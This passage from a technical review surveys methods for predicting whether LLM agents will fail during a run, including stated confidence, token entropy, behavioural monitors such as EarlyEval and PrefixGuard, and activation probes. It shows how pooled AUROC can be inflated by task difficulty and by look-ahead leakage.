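The intervals are wide enough to explain the differences between estimates made before and after the run on SWE-bench Pro, and most of the differences between neighbouring agents on τ-bench. They don't explain the gap between the best agent on GAIA, with an interval of about 0.73 to 0.87, and the ordinary reviews on SWE-bench Pro, whose intervals end at 0.70 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.67 for Claude. This comparison slightly favours GAIA, because its agent ranked first of 15, while the two on SWE-bench Pro weren't chosen for their results. The tasks probably matter too. GAIA mixes simple lookups with long investigations, while most SWE-bench Pro tasks are hard, and tasks of similar difficulty are harder to rank.

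The two evaluations also differed in who judged the work. On GAIA, the agent judged its own work and had a record of every dead end and error message. On SWE-bench Pro, the reviewer saw only the finished patch, so it lacked some of the best evidence that something had gone wrong, such as whether the agent had tried several other approaches first. But Barkan and colleagues' agents also had a full record of their work, and most of them predicted their success no better after finishing than after one tool call.

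Human performance would be a useful comparison, but nobody seems to have measured it on these tasks. Barkan and colleagues cite Cash and colleagues (2025), who compared people and language models on trivia and on guessing the subject of drawings. The models ranked their own answers about as well as people did, or better. Having people attempt several hundred software tasks for the same comparison would be very expensive.

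The AUROCs for success in these studies are all pooled across tasks, so they can't show whether an agent gives a lower chance of success to an attempt that has gone wrong than to a successful attempt at the same task. Princeton repeated its tasks, but GPT-5.5 had mixed results on only five of the τ-bench tasks, which is far too few to tell.

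## Predicting failure while a run is in progress

A monitor can read every command, search and error message in a run, and sometimes the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote. If this evidence shows early enough that the run will fail, the agent's owner can stop it and save most of the cost. In some studies, prediction is barely better than chance until the run is almost over, while in others it is good after a single step.

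### What a monitor can read

The simplest approach is to ask the agent or a second model at every step, instead of once, how confident it is that the run will succeed. In one set-up from *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), a language model reads the conversation so far at each turn, notes the evidence for success and for failure, and gives a probability of failure. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability reaches a chosen threshold.

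The probabilities that the model gives each possible next token are another signal. One can average how improbable the chosen tokens were, or measure the spread of the probabilities by their entropy:

entropy = −(sum over possible tokens of p × log₂ p)

If two continuations have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if they are equally likely. But the continuations may be two wordings of the same plan, so high entropy doesn't always mean uncertainty about the task.

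Agreement between runs is another sign of confidence. If eight attempts at a question all give the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right than any one of eight different answers would be. Checking agreement this way takes about eight times as much compute as a single attempt and requires finished answers, so it can't be used to predict failure during a first attempt.

Any owner can also record the agent's behaviour, such as repeated commands, errors and the time since it last edited a file. Activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text, are available only to someone who runs the model or controls its servers.

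### Confidence during web research

*Last Step Matters* tested most of these signals on web research. Five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, attempted 646 questions eight times each. The questions came from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, which ask for facts that are hard to find online, and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls per run to search Google and read web pages, and they stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each call.

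Stated confidence at the end of a run predicted the outcome well, with an AUROC that averaged 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark and ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. It usually beat measures of agreement between all eight runs, although one of these measures did better on HLE for both models tested.

Halfway through a run, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62, and combining stated confidence with token probabilities didn't help. These figures cover runs of at least 11 steps.

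The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence at different points in a run, averaged over the three research benchmarks. For three of the models, it also shows results on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Model and tasks | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
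| GLM-4.7, research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, research | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6, research | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, command line | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, command line | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7, command line | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The study explains the weak early signal by path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. One question asked for a headmaster from the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% and then 65% confidence. It switched to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize (60%), then combined the two clues (55%). The combined search led it to the Wikipedia page of Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and its confidence rose to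 85%, 90% and then 95%. A monitor that stopped the agent when its confidence fell below 60% would have stopped it at the combined search.

Such switches are common. A program that looked for phrases like "let me try a different approach" found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The program missed about a quarter of the switches in 200 hand-labelled runs, so the true figures are probably higher.

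Confidence became much more informative after the last switch. In GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, AUROC just before that switch was 0.49 on hard questions, 0.54 on medium ones and 0.57 on easy ones. Five steps after the switch, it was 0.74, 0.82 and 0.77 respectively. Because AUROC rose at every difficulty level, differences in difficulty can't explain the whole improvement. But the run is also five steps closer to its end, and the agent may have found more evidence. A live monitor couldn't use this pattern directly, because nobody knows which switch is the last until the run is over.

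The wording of the question may also have weakened the early signal. The question in the main experiments was how likely the current step was to find useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. The study did try asking about the final answer, and the same pattern appeared, but only for one model on two benchmarks.

Early confidence was more useful on command-line tasks, where only half of the runs contained a switch. The study suggests that this is because changes to files persist, which makes an early mistake harder to recover from than a bad search. This pattern can't hold for all coding work, because estimates made halfway through SWE-bench Pro runs were close to chance for two of the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested.

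### Restarting instead of interrupting

*Last Step Matters* also compared two ways of acting on low confidence. In the first, the agent pauses and replans whenever its confidence at any step falls below 80%. In the second, the agent finishes the task, and if its final confidence is below 90%, it starts over with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts in total.

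Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, for both models tested and on all three benchmarks. Part of the reason is that flags were more precise at the end of a run than halfway through. Halfway through, flagging every run with confidence below 90% caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, barely above the average failure rate of 62% for all runs. At the end, the same rule caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed.

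The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the two methods also do different things after an alarm. A fresh attempt that rules out one wrong answer may work better than replanning even if both start at the same time. Restarting is also easier in web research, where searching changes nothing, than in a task where the agent has already cancelled a customer's flight.

### Learning from behaviour

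An agent's behaviour can predict failure earlier in a run than its stated confidence can. In a small experiment in *Last Step Matters*, GLM-5.1 monitored GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's assessments had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor only at the end, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81.

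*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor on thousands of past runs, instead of prompting a model for a prediction, to make benchmarks cheaper by ending a run once its result is nearly certain. In one run, an agent had to fix a function that returned a file path with backslashes. The agent made the correct one-line change at step 23 of 45 and spent the remaining steps testing it.

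EarlyEval describes each partial run with about 500 numbers. These cover the agent's behaviour, the text of the task and the run, and how closely the agent's work resembles the reference solution, if the benchmark has one. One set of decision trees estimates the chance of success, and another estimates the chance of failure. Both estimates are adjusted by Platt scaling, and the program ends the run as soon as either one reaches its threshold, recording the predicted result. Raising the thresholds leads to fewer mistakes but saves less computation.

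Shi and colleagues tested each agent with predictors trained only on other agents. On SWE-bench Verified, with both thresholds at 95%, the program ended 35% of runs early and was correct on 95% of those. This saved 26% of steps and 33% of the text the models would have read. Agents' measured success rates were off by an average of 1.1 percentage points. Lowering the thresholds to 75% saved 63% of steps but raised the average error to 4.1 points.

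An owner who wants the work done has little use for stopping runs that will succeed. The failure predictor alone ended 14.4% of the SWE-bench runs and saved 15.4% of the steps. Of the runs it ended, 3.3% would have succeeded, which is about five lost successes per 1,000 of all runs. That is a good tradeoff if an owner could get the same results on her own tasks.

She probably couldn't at first, because the training data seem to have included other agents' attempts at the same tasks. Ge and colleagues predicted results on this benchmark well just from how often other agents had solved each task, so much of EarlyEval's accuracy may come from recognizing which tasks are usually easy or hard. Leaving out the task description lowered its accuracy only from 95.0% to 94.5%, but the agent's commands and the error messages could still identify the task. The agent's behaviour did matter, since removing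 all behavioural measurements cut the share of steps saved from 26% to 16%, while removing the reference solution cut it only to 25%.

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) label each message in a run by its type, such as "search", "edit" or "execute", and ignore the rest. They then build a finite-state machine, a diagram with one state for each type of activity and arrows for the transitions that occur in past runs. An agent that searches, edits and searches again returns to the "search" state. Across twelve datasets, the diagrams had only 7 to 43 states and took less than a second to build.

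Counting how often one activity follows another in past runs gives the probability of each next activity, and a run that keeps making improbable moves may be failing. Counting transitions separately for successful and failed runs makes this more precise. Suppose that after a failed test, agents edit the code 60% of the time in successful runs and 30% of the time in failed ones. An edit at that point is twice as likely in a successful run, so it adds log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.3) = 1 bit of evidence for success. Averaging this evidence over all steps gives a score for the run.

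On the best of nine datasets with known outcomes, measurements taken at each state predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94 on runs left out of training. A live version ranked failing runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, as more likely to fail than successful ones before the runs had finished. Cho and colleagues compare it with flagging every run, a weak baseline with an AUROC of 0.5. Each state in the diagram depends only on the agent's last activity, so an agent on its first search is in the same state as one on its twentieth.

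*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the run's history. Its monitor is a small neural network that updates its estimate of the risk of failure after every step, using the agent's action and the tool's response. In one example, an agent helps a phone customer who can't send picture messages. The agent repeats several repairs but never switches the phone from 2G to a faster network. The monitor raises an alarm at step 13, and the run fails at step 20.

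Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger it. On four benchmarks, PrefixGuard caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs. Some older methods from software monitoring caught 81% to 100% on three of those benchmarks, but their alarms came too late to save much, with only 3% to 12% of the run left, compared with 15% to 39% for PrefixGuard.

### Reading the model's activations

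The earliest successful predictions in a run come from the model's activations. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in two simulated environments. In TextCraft, the agent makes an item by following recipes that may require other recipes first. In WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that matches a request. Each model made 800 attempts in each environment.

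After each round, Ruan and colleagues took the activations from one layer of the model at the last token of its action and used a logistic regression probe to estimate the chance of failure. In TextCraft, the probe's AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, its AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 by the third, while its AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B stayed near chance for the first two rounds.

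After one round, the activations reflect little more than the task and the agent's first action. Ruan and colleagues tested each probe on tasks it hadn't seen in training, so it couldn't have memorized which ones were hard. But it could still have learned what a hard task looks like, for example a recipe with many steps. Ruling that out requires comparing repeated attempts at the same task, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did.

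Ruan and colleagues check the estimate after each of the first six rounds and stop the run if it exceeds that round's threshold. A successful run has to pass every check. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. The researchers therefore searched 46,656 combinations of strictness levels for the checks to find the one that saved the most text while keeping a chosen share of the successful runs.

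With a target of keeping 90% of successes, the method cut the text the models generated by 25% to 60%, while the best single check cut it by 3% to 40%. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, generating 60% less text while losing a tenth of the successes reduces the text generated per success by about 56%, compared with only about 16% for Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop. With a 97% target, the method would cut the text by 7% to 32%.

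A firm guarantee also takes a fair amount of data. Suppose she tests the chosen thresholds on n new successful runs and they stop none of them. With 95% confidence, the share of successes kept is then at least

0.05^(1/n)

She needs 29 successful runs to guarantee 90%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%, and more if the thresholds stop any of those runs. The guarantee holds regardless of how good the probe is, but only while her tasks stay similar.

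Ruan and colleagues also tried a monitor that used only the number of errors, the length of the output and token probabilities. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, when they aimed to keep 95% of successes, this monitor saved 10% of the text and the probe saved 42%. Adding these measurements to the probe didn't help in any of the six cases. But the measurements are far cruder than the histories PrefixGuard uses, so activations might have a smaller advantage over a better behavioural monitor.

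### Scoring the whole run

Some methods combine evidence from every step into one score. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) calculates 48 numbers from the token probabilities of a finished run. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it fluctuates within a step, what it was in the first and last steps, and how long the run was. A logistic regression turns them into a probability of success. One version penalizes every non-zero weight, which removes most of the 48 numbers when data are scarce. On GAIA, it kept about five.

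The table compares this version with simpler measures on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and HLE. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the ECE.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Token probabilities, last step | 48 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.66, 0.12 | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.75, 0.07 |
| GPQA | 0.59, 0.45 | 0.61, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.10 |
| HLE | 0.61, 0.66 | 0.60, 0.69 | 0.64, 0.03 |

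On HLE, calibration improves enormously but the ranking barely changes, so the regression may have learned little more than that the agent rarely succeeds there. Zhang and colleagues also tried correcting the simpler measures with temperature scaling, which left an ECE of 0.44 on HLE. But in its usual form, temperature scaling can't move a forecast from above 50% to below it, so it can't correct the forecasts of an agent that is confident and nearly always wrong. Platt scaling can make that correction and would have been a fairer comparison.

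The most important measurement varied by benchmark. On GPQA, the regression gave the most weight to the first and last steps, while on SimpleQA the weight was spread across the run. With only 100 to 400 runs to learn from, the regression was more accurate and more stable than neural networks that used the full sequence of probabilities.

*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that how steps depend on each other matters more than their order, and that an early mistake does no harm if nothing later relies on it. Its method, relational uncertainty propagation, links each step to related earlier steps, for example because it repeats one or responds to an error. Each step starts with its own uncertainty, based on entropy or on signs such as a failed tool call, and then receives a weighted average of the uncertainty in the steps linked to it. Links for repetition are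 the strongest. A link's weight falls by a fifth for each additional step of distance, so uncertainty five steps back counts about 40% as much as uncertainty in the previous step.

Ma and colleagues tested this method on six open models and three benchmarks: GAIA, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench. Averaged over the benchmarks, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.58 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.86 for Gemma-4-31B. It beat the best of five other methods by 0.01 to 0.05 for every model, and scored highest in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Replacing the links with random ones lowered the AUROC for one model from 0.72 to 0.68, the same as with no links, so the links seem to carry some information. But the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of method. Plain entropy scored 0.81 on Gemma-4-31B, higher than the new method did on any of the other five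 models.

Good forecasts for each step don't guarantee a good forecast for the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in a review of 120 papers. Suppose each run has ten steps, each step has a 90% chance of going right, and the run succeeds only if every step does. If mistakes are independent, 35% of runs succeed. If all the mistakes fall in the same runs, 90% succeed, and if no two mistakes fall in the same run, none do. The step forecasts are perfectly calibrated in all three cases. Lin and colleagues found that mistakes in real runs do depend on each other, so multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the wrong answer.

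### Which signals hold up in new settings

The confidence a model states at the end of a run predicts failure well on some tasks and no better than chance on others, even for the same model. For Qwen3.5-27B, *Last Step Matters* reports an AUROC of 0.92 on BrowseComp and 0.85 on Terminal-Bench, but Ma and colleagues report 0.49 on τ²-bench's airline tasks and 0.52 on its retail tasks. This is probably because a research agent can check its answer against the question, while a customer-service agent that has misunderstood a policy doesn't notice its mistake. Results on HLE also differ between studies. *Last Step Matters* reports AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86, while Zhang and colleagues, who used other models and another scaffold, report 0.61.

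Token probabilities are less dependable. In *Last Step Matters*, the AUROC of perplexity, a measure of how improbable the agent's words were, ranged from 0.48 to 0.85 in the last step. Ma and colleagues found that the probability of the agent's text had an AUROC of 0.21 on the airline tasks. That is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so failed runs usually had more probable text than successful ones, although Ma and colleagues describe the result as close to guessing.

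Monitors that track an agent's behaviour seem to work better with a new model than with a new scaffold. Cho and colleagues built one diagram from the runs of four models on τ²-bench, and it could reproduce every sequence of activities from each model, which suggests that the tools and instructions shape behaviour more than the model does. On Terminal-Bench, with a threshold of 90%, EarlyEval's failure predictor saved 25% of steps when the agent's model was new to it, but only 5% when the scaffold was. With the new scaffold, it raised far fewer alarms, though 93% of them were still correct.

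A monitor that still ranks runs well in a new setting may need a new threshold. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested its monitor on 1,882 runs from another project. The AUROC was a respectable 0.745, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their regression on multiple-choice questions and applied it to HLE. The AUROC was as good as after training on HLE itself, but the ECE was 0.50 instead of 0.03. An owner who adopts someone else's monitor should therefore set its thresholds again using her own runs. Probes also need retraining, because activations differ from model to model. Ruan and colleagues trained a new set for every combination of model and environment.

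Any monitor can use the number of steps so far as a signal, with almost no extra computation. Agents tend to finish easy tasks quickly, so a run that is still going at step 40 is more likely to be on a hard one. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, with four models and up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a forecast based only on the step number. Combining all the steps also hid overconfidence late in the run. If agents state 60% at step 10 and succeed 70% of the time, but state 60% at step 40 and succeed 50% of the time, the two errors cancel in the average. The agent would then look well calibrated even though it is overconfident in long runs, which are the most expensive.

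## Comparing repeated attempts at the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use their two Django tasks, which an agent solved nine times and once in ten attempts, to compare pooled and within-task AUROC. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the easy task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the hard one a 10% chance. The 20 runs contain ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs:

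| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Predictor's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |

Counting each tie as half gives 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each task, every pair is a tie, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50.

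### Splitting pooled AUROC into two parts

Every pair of a success and a failure comes either from the same task or from two different tasks. If w is the share of pairs from the same task, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

In the Django example, w is 18/100 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. When the data include several models, "the same task" means the same task attempted by the same model.

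On a real benchmark, w is far smaller. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the number of same-task pairs but quadruples the total number of pairs. For U tasks with the same number of attempts each,

w = (1 ÷ U) × (average of q(1 − q) over tasks) ÷ (Q(1 − Q))

where q is a task's success rate and Q is the success rate over all runs. If all tasks are equally hard, w is 1/U. If they differ, w is smaller, because a task that the agent always solves or always fails contributes no same-task pairs. With 500 tasks, w therefore can't exceed 0.2%. For one model that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied on 500 tasks, it was 0.068%.

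With w at 0.068%, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.0003 to the pooled AUROC if the cross-task ranking stays the same. A monitor that could spot failing runs would probably also rank runs of different tasks better. But its pooled AUROC alone wouldn't distinguish it from a predictor that had only learned which tasks are hard.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, derives the same formula for language models solving mathematics problems and adds that w is exactly zero when a study has only one attempt per problem. The AUROC in such a study, however high, can't show by itself that a predictor has learned anything about the attempt.

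### How far task difficulty alone can go

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied this to four public collections of repeated runs. The last column gives the number of model-task pairs with at least one success and one failure. Within-task AUROC is defined only for these pairs.

| Collection | Models | Runs | Tasks | w | Mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 3 versions of Llama 3 | 80,036 | 3,591 | 0.025% | 926 |
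| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 0.0034% | 1,741 |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 0.0088% | 500 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 0.068% | 203 |

The first two collections consist of coding tasks, and LiveClawBench covers ten kinds of assistant work. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected the Laguna runs for *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, along with ten runs per task from the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

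Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a "difficulty oracle" to find out how high a pooled AUROC can get without any information about the run. It scores each run by how often the same model failed its other attempts at the same task. The oracle had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. Its within-task AUROC was 0.500 on both.

The within-task figure needs a slightly different oracle that gives all attempts at a task the same score. An oracle that left out the run being scored would rank the failure above the success in every pair. In the Django task with nine successes in ten attempts, the failed run would get the highest score because the other nine runs all succeeded, while each successful run would be scored on eight successes and one failure.

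The oracle needs a record of earlier attempts, but a predictor that uses cruder information can also have a high pooled AUROC. LiveClawBench sorts its tasks into three difficulty tiers, on which agents failed 31%, 71% and 96% of runs. A predictor that used only a task's tier and subject area had a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.732 to 0.752 for predictors that used the beginning of the run. Choosing a monitor by pooled AUROC would therefore have favored one that uses nothing from the run. The predictors that used the beginning of the run had within-task AUROCs between 0.498 and 0.542.

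A predictor that used only the identity of the acting model had a pooled AUROC of 0.568. Differences in ability between agents therefore explain little here, although they inflated the scores of Ge and colleagues' baseline.

On LiveClawBench, a predictor that used only the results of other attempts had a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Adding the whole current run improved the ranking a little, raising the AUROC to 0.923, but hardly improved the probabilities, leaving the Brier score at 0.103.

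The same can happen outside coding. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated the oracle's pooled AUROC for 18 combinations of model, agent set-up and customer-service domain on τ²-bench, and the median was 0.855.

### What monitors can tell about a single run

On the SWE-agent runs, a predictor that used the agent's behaviour and the text of the run got better at recognizing failing attempts as it read more:

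| Turns read | Runs that got this far | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Given one successful and one failed run of the same task, the predictor correctly identifies the failure about 60% of the time after ten turns. Many runs end before turn 20, so part of the apparent improvement might come from a change in which runs remain. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore followed only the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. The within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

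On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from two turns to twenty, while the pooled AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67. The predictors for the two collections used different measurements, but repeating the SWE-agent test with the eight measurements from SWE-rebench changed the within-task AUROC by at most 0.035. The measurements therefore don't seem to explain the difference between the two collections.

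Monitors from other research groups did little better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the finite-state monitor of Cho and colleagues from its published description. On complete SWE-agent runs, the copy's pooled AUROC was 0.806, close to the 0.799 that Cho and colleagues report. After one turn, its pooled AUROC was 0.565 and its within-task AUROC was 0.507.

Code is available for EarlyEval, the monitor that Shi and colleagues built to shorten benchmark runs. On SWE-rebench, its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when its predictions could only have been based on the task. After five steps, its within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52, depending on the version. At the end of the run, the within-task AUROC was still below 0.58, while the pooled AUROC reached 0.77.

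A model's activations might contain evidence about whether an attempt will fail that its behaviour doesn't show. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on activations from four layers of Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after one, three, five and ten turns. The within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one Qwen probe, with an AUROC of 0.551, was significantly better than chance after correction for the number of tests.

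When the researchers added a feature that revealed the outcome, the probes reached an AUROC of 1, which showed that they were working. The researchers could also predict from the activations which code repository the agent was working on, almost perfectly in the best case. A probe can use this information to predict failure if some repositories are harder than others.

Run length can mislead in the same way. For Laguna, a predictor that used only the number of tokens and turns so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best activation probe at all four checkpoints, but its within-task AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, about chance. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) found that failed runs tend to be longer when comparing runs by one agent, but are often shorter when comparing different agents on one task. This is probably because an agent works longer on hard tasks, while on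 any given task the more careful agents take more steps and succeed more often. Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using length alone to detect failure.

### Later in the run, and for weaker models

Some of the difficulty of early prediction may be unavoidable. If an agent makes its fatal mistake at turn 30, a monitor at turn five can predict it only if something earlier made the mistake more likely. Training a predictor to rank attempts at the same task helped only slightly on the SWE-agent runs, giving a within-task AUROC of 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five.

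Within-task AUROC also seems to depend on how strong the model is. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, it fell as capability rose (rank correlation −0.66, p = 0.004), from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. On the SWE-agent runs, it was 0.636 after ten turns for the smallest Llama model (8 billion parameters) and 0.569 for the largest (405 billion).

The figures for individual models are rough. LiveClawBench has about three attempts per model and task, so each mixed task gives only two pairs. If the 500 mixed cases were spread evenly, each model would have about 29, and a monitor with no skill could score from about 0.35 to 0.65 by chance. The weakest model's failures were clearly predictable, but the monitor's scores on the two strongest models could reflect little or no skill.

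Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat the trend as an association, because the models differ in more than capability. The trend may arise because weak agents often fail visibly, by looping or issuing malformed commands, while strong agents more often fail through a misunderstanding that looks reasonable. It would also help explain why prediction improved during the runs of the Llama models but not during those of Qwen3-Coder-480B. If it continues, monitors tested on small open models will look better than they would on the strongest current agents.

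### Checkpoints that give away how long a run will last

Many studies test a monitor after it has read a fixed fraction of each run, such as the first quarter. This is impossible during a live run because its total length isn't known yet. The checkpoint's position can also reveal the outcome, since it depends on that length.

Suppose every successful run lasts 20 turns and every failed run lasts 40. At the 25% mark, the monitor has five turns from each successful run and ten from each failed one. Counting the turns would predict every outcome correctly, for an AUROC of 1. Someone watching a live run at turn five can't do this, because the run might be a quarter or an eighth of the way through. Researchers call this error look-ahead leakage, because the prediction uses information from the future.

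Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect with their copy of Cho and colleagues' monitor:

| What the predictor used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First 25% of each run | 0.630 |
| A fixed number of turns, similar to the average at the 25% mark | 0.566 |
| A fixed number of tokens | 0.571 |
| Only the final length of the run | 0.614 |

About half of the monitor's advantage over chance disappeared when it could no longer infer the run's length.

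Cho and colleagues report that their method reaches 92% of its final AUROC halfway through SWE-agent runs. They argue that it measures more than length, because their structural features have an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.659 for length alone. This is good evidence that the features contain information besides length, but the comparison pools different tasks, so that information could be about task difficulty. The comparison also doesn't correct the early checkpoints for leakage.

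*Last Step Matters* and Kaddour et al. also measured confidence at fractions of a run. Their estimates didn't directly use the number of steps, but run length could still leak into them if an agent's confidence falls with every step. Longer runs would then have lower confidence at the halfway mark, which would raise the AUROC if longer runs fail more often. Most of their mid-run AUROCs were low, so this leakage wouldn't weaken their conclusion that early confidence is a poor guide to whether a run will fail.

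### The same pattern in reasoning problems

Researchers have reported probes that predict whether a language model will answer a mathematics problem correctly, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, sometimes after only four tokens. Bulut tested how much of this performance could be due to the difficulty of the problem.

The first test used 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. Bulut scored each solution by the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems, the model had made only one other attempt. This score uses neither the problem nor the solution, but it had an AUROC of 0.873, well within the range of the published probes.

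Bulut then rebuilt one of those probes using 128 problems that a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had attempted 256 times each. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.84 in the original study. On the 22 problems with enough of both right and wrong answers, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). Within problems, the probe was no better than chance at any of ten checkpoints up to 512 tokens.

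The pooled AUROC also fell, to about 0.55 by the 32nd token. If the probe had been detecting how the solution was going, it would probably have improved as the model wrote more. Bulut's explanation is that the first activations still carry information about the problem the model has just read, and that this information fades as the model writes.

Bulut trained a probe on activations after subtracting each problem's average. It distinguished right from wrong attempts at the same problem slightly better than chance, with a within-problem AUROC of 0.556 at 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong. For two of them, the wrong solutions were four to six times shorter than the right ones, because the model sometimes answered without working through the problem. The three problems accounted for 84 of 2,178 failures, so a monitor that caught only those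 would miss 96% of failures.

Other studies found similar drops with different models. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 solutions per question from each of four models. Ordinary probes had a lower AUROC when comparing solutions to the same question than when comparing solutions across questions. Averaged over the models, it fell from 0.68 to 0.55 on grade-school mathematics, from 0.66 to 0.51 on harder mathematics, and from 0.72 to 0.52 on logic puzzles. In one of the twelve combinations of model and task type, it only fell from 0.63 to 0.62.

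Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about token probabilities in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. In all five models they tested, token probabilities were better for identifying questions the model would usually get right than for picking out the right answers to a given question. Information about the question appeared early in the text, while the weaker information about the answer was mostly near the end. Similarly, agents' failures in the SWE-agent data became easier to recognize as the runs went on.

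*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe that read activations before the model had stated its answer. On 73 pairs of right and wrong answers, the probe had a within-question AUROC of 0.740 (interval 0.636 to 0.831). A simple program that used only the words in the same 48 tokens did just as well. The study therefore supports early prediction in some settings, but not the idea that activations reveal information missing from the text.

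### What the high scores of monitors mean

Cho and colleagues' best AUROC, 0.94 on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, is a pooled figure for complete runs. It shows that their measurements are related to failure, but not that an owner could use them to tell a bad attempt from a good one at the same task. Differences in task difficulty alone could produce a similar score. Across τ²-bench's domains, a predictor that knew each task's exact failure rate would have a pooled AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. That is the upper limit for a predictor based only on difficulty, and nobody has worked out how much of Cho and colleagues' result comes from difficulty.

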